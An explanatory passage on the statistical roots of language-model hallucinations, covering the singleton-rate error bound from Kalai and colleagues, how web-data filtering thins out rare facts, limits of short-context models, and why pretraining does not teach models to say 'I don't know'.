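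The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations occurring only once in a sample is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements concern people mentioned once, about a fifth of further statements would concern people the corpus never mentions. A model that imitates the source of the text has to produce such statements too, and it can only guess the dates.

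The exact theorem says that, with probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies in one particular respect, and ordinary pretraining makes it small. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also show that some learning method comes close to this limit, so the singleton rate describes the lowest error rate a model with accurate probabilities can achieve.

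Filtering can make this problem worse, because it removes true statements as well as false ones. Suppose five pages mention a fact and each independently has a 13% chance of passing RefinedWeb's rules. Half the time no page survives, and another 37% of the time exactly one does. Only 13% of these facts would still appear more than once. The unfiltered pool contains more repetitions of rare facts but also more errors about them, and for most facts nobody has measured which effect is larger.

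Some errors come from the model rather than the data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the "she" or "he" came earlier in the sentence. If both sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however clean the corpus is.

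A model that answered "I don't know" to every doubtful question would make none of these errors, but ordinary pretraining doesn't produce such a model because it rewards matching the frequencies in the text. Later training can teach a model to admit uncertainty, although Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give no credit for doing so. Later training also makes a model less likely to repeat some falsehoods from its corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.
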